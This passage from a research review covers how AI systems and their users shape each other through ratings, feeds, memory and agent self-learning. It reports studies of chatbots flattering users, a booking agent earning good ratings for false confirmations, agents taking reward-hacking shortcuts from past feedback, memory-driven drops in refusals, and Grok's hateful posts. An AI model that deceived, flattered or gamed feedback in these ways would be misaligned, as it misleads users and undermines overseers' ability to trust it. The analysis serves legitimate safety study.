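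The last step assumes what it needs to show, since both hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. The broader argument is more convincing for coding than for most other uses, because a programmer can run the code, usually responds within an hour, and has good reason to reject code that fails. Even so, Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring, not user complaints, caught the decline in edits.

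The argument is weaker where users can't see the harm. In the simulated booking setting, a false confirmation earned a good rating because the traveler wouldn't discover the lie until later. Similarly, a code edit that works but contains a security flaw may stay in place for months and count as a success the whole time.

User ratings fail to expose bad behavior that users like. In Meta's test, the chatbot version with the most obvious reward hacking also got the most hearts, and the researchers found the problem by reading conversations. Users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in the A/B test seemed to like it. After the full release, users' feedback helped expose the problem within days, so real users can be a safeguard even when their average rating is misleading. But some people may want the flattery back. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* reports that OpenAI got many complaints from users asking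 for the old model after it reduced sycophancy. This is one forum comment, and it also blames lower usage limits and weaker models for the discontent. Experiments on how flattery affects people give firmer evidence.

Measuring satisfaction later, as OpenAI promised to do, would help with harms that users take time to discover. It wouldn't necessarily help with harms they never discover, or with a chatbot that people return to because they have come to depend on it, a problem familiar from social media feeds ranked by engagement. Some researchers expect training for long-term rewards to make manipulation worse, because it gives a model more time to influence the person. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they don't find this reassuring because their training was unstable at that length.

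Cursor expects user feedback on Composer to change as Composer takes on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think users' reactions will be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. Users will also have seen less of how Composer did the work, so mistakes that don't show in the result are more likely to go unnoticed. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. A version trained on one company's programmers could learn which mistakes they tend to miss as well as their coding conventions.

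## How do these systems change the people who use them?

A chatbot trained on ratings learns what its users like. Using the chatbot can change what they like, how they judge things and what they can do without help. If their later ratings, clicks and decisions go into the next round of training, the system learns partly from its own effect on people. Experiments have measured separate parts of this cycle, usually over minutes or weeks.

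### How people absorb a system's errors

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people pick up a system's bias, in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They partly corrected themselves, giving that answer 57% of the time in the first block of trials and 52% in the later ones.

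The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. The bias grew because the answers were noisy. People had been right only 63% of the time, so the faces were a weak guide to their answers, and the network could predict the answers better by favoring the more common one. To check this explanation, the researchers trained a network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". Nothing in a face predicts a random label, so the best strategy was to answer "more sad" every time, and the network did. When the labels were accurate apart from an added 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

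A new group of 50 people then did the task alongside the biased network. For each set of faces, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also changed. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 50.7% in the first block with it, and 61.4% in the last. After 300 trials, their first answers showed about three quarters of the network's bias.

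People did not pass on bias to each other in this way. In a parallel version of the experiment, 50 people studied the first group's answers and then said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. Participants who worked with these human partners showed no drift and changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements.

The network's stronger bias explains part of the difference, and participants' belief that they were dealing with an AI explains another part. When the researchers presented the network as a person, participants still drifted, but only to 55.3%. When the researchers labelled people's answers as an AI's, participants drifted to 54.6%, although such answers had no detectable effect when labelled correctly. It is reasonable to trust a trained system more if it is usually better at the task, so even sensible users will find this kind of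 error hard to avoid.

How much people absorb varies a lot with the task. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. A program that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their own estimates by only about 2 points. A program that gave correct answers cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had equal influence.

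Glickman and Sharot also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. Before and after viewing such images for 1.5 seconds at a time, participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32% to 38%, but it did not rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

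Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass through it. They did not train another network on the people who had drifted, or test whether the drift outlasted the session. A rough calculation suggests that whether the bias grows depends on how much of it people absorb. In the faces task, the network multiplied people's bias by five and people took on three quarters of the result, so a full pass through the loop would multiply the original bias by almost four. If people took on only 8%, as they did in the dots task, the bias would shrink by more than half. The retraining theorems are similar in that the loop dies out when the response is weak enough.

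### What flattery does to people

The faces had a correct answer. Disputes between friends often don't, and there a chatbot's most important bias may be toward the person asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people on three kinds of text:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often.
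- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute, the readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This headline figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the paper labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and that rate was zero on the Reddit posts.

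The flattery can be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Users in the study could not tell when a model was being too agreeable.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

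In the live chats, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right", or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were 10%, or half a point, less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the effect was about 1.5 to 2 times as large for feeling in the right and two to three times as large for willingness to repair, which is a reason to rely more on the live chats. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

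People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. The effect of flattery on their judgment of the conflict did not depend on whether the tone was warm or neutral, or on whether they were told the reply came from a person or an AI. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

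These experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault, so some of the people the chatbot reassured may have been in the right. The main outcomes were the intentions people stated immediately after one conversation.

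### The published critique and a longer study

In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the paper. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison with people. The human baselines "may not adequately capture the dynamics of real-world social interactions", Meng wrote, since people flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A poster's close friends might have been as supportive as the chatbots.

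Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute as the baseline because many users treat a chatbot's answer as a neutral outside opinion. They add that their results also held when they used online crowdworkers instead, and accept that nobody knows how friends would compare. Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it has less bearing on the experiments, which compared flattering replies with critical ones.

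In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations on topics the researchers chose because uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

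Over the three weeks, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. Both groups still preferred to take personal questions to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the flattered group. The researchers detected no effect on how understood participants felt by other people, their intellectual humility, or their emotional well-being.

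The difference in social satisfaction was small, a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory. Both groups talked to a chatbot equally often, so flattery is the likely cause. Prior loneliness doesn't explain the result either, since people with weaker social ties were not more affected.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,099 people each had one conversation about a personal conflict. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a flattering one did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. This seems at odds with the results of Cheng and colleagues, but the experiments don't directly contradict each other because the two teams asked different questions. Part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from criticism making people more humble.

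### From liking flattery to training on it

Cheng and colleagues warn that users' preference for flattery gives developers little reason to remove it, and that training on users' satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. The argument has several steps, with evidence of different quality:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models affirm users more than uninvolved people do | Measured by Cheng and colleagues in 11 models |
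| People prefer the flattering replies | Measured as ratings, choices and stated willingness to return, but not as actual return over months |
| Developers train on users' reactions | Documented for some products, including Meta's chatbot and ChatGPT |
| This training makes models more flattering | Shown with simulated users, and a likely contributor to the GPT-4o episode |
| Flattered users come to reward flattery more strongly | Not measured directly |

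The first four steps are enough to produce a flattering chatbot, because people like flattery before they use one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

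The problem would keep growing only if being flattered makes people want more flattery. Each new version would then learn from users who want it more than the previous users did. The three-week study offers only weak support for this. Participants felt more understood by the flattering chatbot with each session, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But their other ratings, such as how good they felt afterward, stayed flat or fell slightly.

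In an opinion paper without data, *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, Compton and Nagendran (2026) suggest one way users' appetite for flattery could grow. People learn social skills from reactions that depend on how they behave, such as a friend's silence after a hurtful joke. A chatbot that approves of everything gives no such feedback, and adolescents who rely on it might get less practice at accepting correction. A simpler possibility is that nobody's taste changes, but people who dislike flattery stop using the product. The remaining ratings would then favor flattery more than before, and a developer who looked only at the ratings couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

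### What ranking by engagement selects

Social media companies have trained systems on users' reactions for much longer than chatbot developers have. A feed algorithm typically predicts how likely a user is to click, like, share, comment on or keep watching each available post, and puts the highest-scoring posts near the top. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which sensational, moralizing and insulting posts, and posts hostile to the other political side, got more engagement. Most of that research is correlational, but a field experiment supports a causal link for insulting or "toxic" posts.

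*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured which posts X's algorithm selects. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
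|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

X's algorithm favored popular posts, as one would expect from a system built to increase engagement, and more than halved the share of news. Its slight tilt toward conservative posts could come from what users engage with or from the company's choices, and the data don't show which. X could also change the algorithm at any time.

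### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

The largest early experiments found that changing the feed had little political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

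Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its effects. They randomly assigned X users to a feed with the algorithm on or off for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants had already been using each feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

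Switching the algorithm on increased people's use of X and made their political opinions more conservative. Users with the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the policy and news questions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. Party identification, hostility toward the other party and well-being did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, in line with the results from Meta.

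One explanation is the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts was then 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds, which no algorithm ranks, than in those of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. Researchers have therefore observed much of a feedback loop in a real product, in which the system changed what people chose and those choices changed what they saw next.

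This explanation is less certain because participants had chosen their original feed themselves, and only 24% had been using the chronological one, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study also didn't turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, which would directly test whether the effect lasts.

Other researchers have changed the ranking instead of removing it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in people's X feeds for about a week. According to Northeastern University, people who saw these posts lower in their feeds felt about 2 points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw them higher felt about 2 points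 cooler. The extension removed no posts, and participants could hardly notice the difference. Piccardi (2025), one of the researchers, reports that the reranking also affected participants' emotions.

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last over a longer period. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used an extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings. One ranking favored posts that showed compassion or reasoning and moved insults lower, while another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

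Together, the five rankings reduced the main index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States. The researchers found no effect on well-being, political knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

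These effects are small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones. It also changed only individual users' feeds. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might start writing different posts, which is the exogenous feedback described earlier in the example of editors and headlines. An experiment that randomizes individual users can't measure this effect, whether good or bad.

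### Do chatbots tighten the loop?

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu argue that conversational AI could connect observation, adaptation and influence more closely than a social media feed does. They point to four features. A chatbot writes its own content, so it can answer a user's latest objection instead of picking from existing posts. It can use what people tell it about their fears and relationships, which clicks reveal only indirectly. With persistent memory, it can carry this information into later conversations. And people use the same assistant for work, health, shopping and personal problems, so what it learns in one area can affect its advice in another.

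Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say they have not compared the size of the effects. The differences they describe are real, and private conversations are also harder for outsiders to inspect than public posts. But feeds strengthen the loop in ways that chatbots don't, because other people can see a post's likes and its writer can adapt to what ranks well.

The existing experiments can't show whether chatbots change people more than feeds do. Three weeks of conversations with a flattering chatbot lowered social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations, which is larger than the political effects in the feed experiments. However, the experiments measured different outcomes, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to hold regular conversations on topics chosen to make flattery matter. Their chatbot also had no persistent memory, the feature that seems most likely to make chatbots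 different from feeds.

Past research on feeds is a reason for caution, because it shows that a plausible mechanism can turn out to be weak in practice. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that personalized ranking encloses users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content, as many people had expected it to. Researchers can also miss an effect by testing the wrong change, as may have happened in the Meta experiments, which only switched the algorithm off.

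Li and colleagues are concerned with harms that accumulate, which can happen only if effects last from one use to the next. There is little evidence that they do. Glickman and Sharot did not follow people after the session, and Cheng and colleagues measured effects right after one conversation. Ibrahim, Gauthier, Stray and their colleagues studied people for weeks or months, but only while the chatbot or feed was still in use. The clearest sign of a lasting change is the list of accounts that people follow on X, which stays the same until they edit it.

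### Loss of skill among endoscopists

Relying on a system can also affect what people are able to do without it. One of the best-measured cases is colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

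*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors in the study, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, then used the tool in some examinations and not in others. The study compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

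The study is good evidence that doctors' unaided work changed, but weaker evidence that the tool caused the change. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the tool throughout. Other changes at the centers, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed to the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill, and the study did not measure whether any patient later developed cancer.

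If the tool caused the decline in doctors' unaided detection rate, that decline would also distort later evaluations. Suppose doctors using the tool find adenomas in 30% of examinations. In a trial with doctors new to the tool, whose unaided rate is 28.4%, the measured benefit would be 1.6 points. In a trial at the same centers three months later, it would be 7.6 points because the unaided rate had fallen to 22.4%, even though patients were no better off.

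In the dots experiment, by contrast, the accurate program improved people's own estimates, possibly because they had to give an estimate before seeing the program's answer, so each answer worked as a correction. The colonoscopy tool marks the screen while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may get less practice at searching. If this is right, the timing of advice could affect whether people learn from a system or come to depend on it, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test the idea.

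### Emotional dependence and mental health

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people on chatbots and loneliness. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text or one of two voices, and to different types of conversation, but let them choose how long to use it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi et al., 2026) reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But as Li and colleagues note, the updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

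The association between heavy use and loneliness could have arisen even if the chatbot affected nobody. Suppose lonely people use it for 30 minutes a day and others for 10. The heavy users will be lonelier at the end of the month because they were lonelier at the start. Measuring loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for people who turned to the chatbot because their lives got worse during the month. Surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression have the same problem.

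Some evidence points to benefits. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely right after using an AI companion, and Hopkins and colleagues cite two reviews of randomized trials in which chatbots designed for therapy seemed to reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. Neither finding shows that months of use are good for people, or that a general-purpose chatbot would work as well as one designed for treatment.

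The most serious concern is about people in crisis. According to Hopkins and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that over 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure does not measure how many of them ChatGPT has harmed or helped. News reports have described teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and such cases have prompted laws on companion chatbots. Hopkins and colleagues write that direct causal links have not been established.

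Average results, such as the three-week study's finding of no effect on well-being, can't rule out severe harm to a few people. A harm that affects one user in ten thousand would probably not appear among 1,364 participants, but it would affect 10,000 people among 100 million users. Finding it would require reports of individual cases and a way to compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot. Researchers could test the more common question of whether heavy use makes people lonelier by asking a random selection of heavy users to stop for a while, as earlier experiments did with Facebook.

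## Can behavior change after release without retraining?

A system's behavior can change even if its parameters don't, because its output also depends on its context. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, writes this as

P_θ(d | c)

which is the probability of each possible output d, given the parameters θ and the context c. Besides the stored context described earlier, c includes the conversation so far and any documents or tool results the system has fetched. A developer who freezes the model fixes θ but not c. Outputs can also return as inputs, as when a coding agent reads a file that it wrote last week.

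When a system's behavior changes within one conversation, this is control feedback, and the effect ends with the conversation. Persistent memory carries the effect into later sessions, so data from use keeps altering how the system acts, much as retraining would, but usually for one user at a time.

### One mistaken entry over four sessions

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as extracting short notes from a conversation, retrieving relevant ones later, and inserting them into the model's context. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a set of notes about the user at the start of each conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

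A constructed example shows how an error can spread through these steps:

1. A user writes that blood-pressure tablets are necessary only on days with a high reading. The chatbot explains that the readings are normal because of the tablets. The user says thanks and changes the subject. The memory system stores "Needs blood-pressure tablets only on high-reading days" and leaves out the correction.
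2. Two weeks later, the user asks for a packing list for a ten-day trip. The chatbot suggests four tablets, and the memory system stores "Takes four tablets per ten days".
3. The user asks for a summary of current medicines for a new dentist. The chatbot writes that the user takes the tablets occasionally, and the user sends the summary.
4. The user asks whether daily tablets are really necessary. The context now has two notes that suggest they aren't, and the second looks like independent support for the first.

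Qiu would call the first step a fidelity failure, in which the system distorts information while summarizing it. Bensal and colleagues found this failure in real memory products, which often stored the user's misconception without the assistant's correction. They tested how one earlier conversation affected one later question, but did not follow notes that were based on other notes, as happens in the second step here.

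### How much memory changes a model's answers

Bensal and colleagues had language models write conversations in which a simulated user expresses a misconception. They then asked a model a related multiple-choice question and gave it the earlier conversation in full, or only the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. Their main measure was how often a model gave up an answer it had got right without any context and chose the user's wrong one instead. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

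| What the model received | Switched to the user's error, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions | Switched to the user's error, science and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 78.6% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 62.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 3.5% |

The moral questions had two options, so with Mem0 the model did little better than guessing. Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, per question, so the amount of text was not the problem. Switching was much rarer on the science questions, possibly because a note about a user's moral views, unlike a note about their views on physics, can look like a standard the user wants the model to apply.

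With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism. The tablet user could therefore have prevented most of the trouble by writing "I see, I was wrong" in the first session. Notes also corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong moral answers when a simulated user had been right.

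These conversations were synthetic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real ones from 38 American students, who sent a study chatbot an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault on the user's part.

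| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

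For three of the five models, a short profile of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Bensal and colleagues varied the notes and the wording around them separately, and found that both mattered but the notes mattered more. Even long factual chats that had nothing to do with the user raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

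Pulipaka and colleagues report far higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median model failed 97% of the tests for sycophancy caused by memory, and 53% of the tests for applying a memory from one part of life to another where it was irrelevant. But they used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figures show that the weakness is widespread but don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. The students' conversations are a better guide to everyday use, and in those the effect ranged from zero to 45 points depending on the model. OpenAI's finding that memory worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but not broadly, is consistent with these mixed results.

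### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Even accurate memories of a user can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests with and without three retrieved notes about a simulated user's hobbies, work and plans. The notes were accurate and contained nothing malicious. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 14.5% without memory to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9% to between 21% and 31%. GPT-4o-mini started higher, at 23%, and rose by only four to seven points.

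Guo and colleagues call the mechanism intent legitimation. In one of their examples, the notes mention that the user hikes, and the model treats a request it should refuse as a question about campfires. To test this explanation, they added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly when the request matched the theme. This supports their explanation, because extra text alone would have increased them for all requests. The problem is hard to fix by cleaning up the memory, because a filter for false or malicious notes would find none.

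### Agents that revise their own memory and tools

In current products, an agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some agents also write notes about their own work and reuse them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how this affects safety. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary software problems three times, summarizing useful strategies as it went. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context but its parameters unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

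This is a very large change to result from notes about fixing bugs. But the comparison agent had no notes, so the drop in the refusal rate could have come from the strategies themselves or from the additional text.

Agents can also learn bad shortcuts from their own successes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the usual design: the agent saves episodes that earned good feedback and looks them up when a new task seems similar. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent has memories of refunds followed by high ratings, so it starts to offer refunds nobody asked for. In another, a medical agent offers reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who has been shot, because they had satisfied earlier patients. This is reward hacking without training, because the record of past ratings in the context serves as the reward signal.

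In 40 such cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the shortcut more than 60% of the time. The researchers had written the past episodes by hand to make the shortcut tempting, so real agents may take it less often. They got similar results when a simulated service agent built up its own history.

New tools change both what an agent can do and what it is likely to do. Agents built on strong models created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. When they looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. A release test can't cover a tool that an agent writes or downloads months later.

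### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of a sudden change in instructions involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it that day and later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

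xAI traced the problem to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which was live for 16 hours. The update added a set of outdated instructions to those Grok was already following. By removing instructions in turn and testing the results, xAI identified three that had caused the behavior. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

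When Grok answered someone on X, its context included the earlier posts in the thread. According to xAI, the instruction to match the tone of those posts led Grok to follow them even when they were hateful, instead of declining to respond. The posts supplied much of the extremist content, and the instructions changed how Grok used it. Neither alone would probably have been enough to produce the hateful replies. X already had plenty of extremist posts on July 6, before the instructions changed, and matching the tone of a gardening thread would have done little harm.

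Imitation of a thread does not explain the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok sometimes made without any prompting. xAI had also made a different change over the July 4 weekend. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok's public instructions now included a direction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's explanation concerns the later update, and outsiders could not repeat its tests. The developer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published history of instructions. Anyone who relied on that history would have had an incomplete record of Grok's instructions.

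The posts later affected a newer model, Grok 4, through its web searches. In a July 15 statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one, found a viral meme about the earlier incident, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had removed the faulty instructions a week before, but it could not remove the jokes and news reports they had led to. It changed Grok's instructions again to deal with the new problem.

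### What groups of agents add

A system's context increasingly includes other AI agents. Several copies of a model can together produce results that no test of a single copy would predict, even if every copy works as intended.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The developer, human or AI, had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

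In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With the preview version of Claude Mythos, the strongest model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will do from its model's capability, or from how the same model's team did on another task.

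Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Each coding agent on a team wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they found it. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in these three respects. This statistical adjustment doesn't prove cause, and the same explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

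The attempted remedies give further support. Group chats, code reviews between agents, and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the authority to change any part of it, usually helped. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. The study covered only Claude models. It also used the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases.

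The agents in that experiment shared a goal, but those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each work for a different person and share a limited resource. The paper compares them with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of urgent patients who got a timely appointment without another patient losing theirs for good.

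| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The separate agents could message each other in all three settings. In the fourth, where agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

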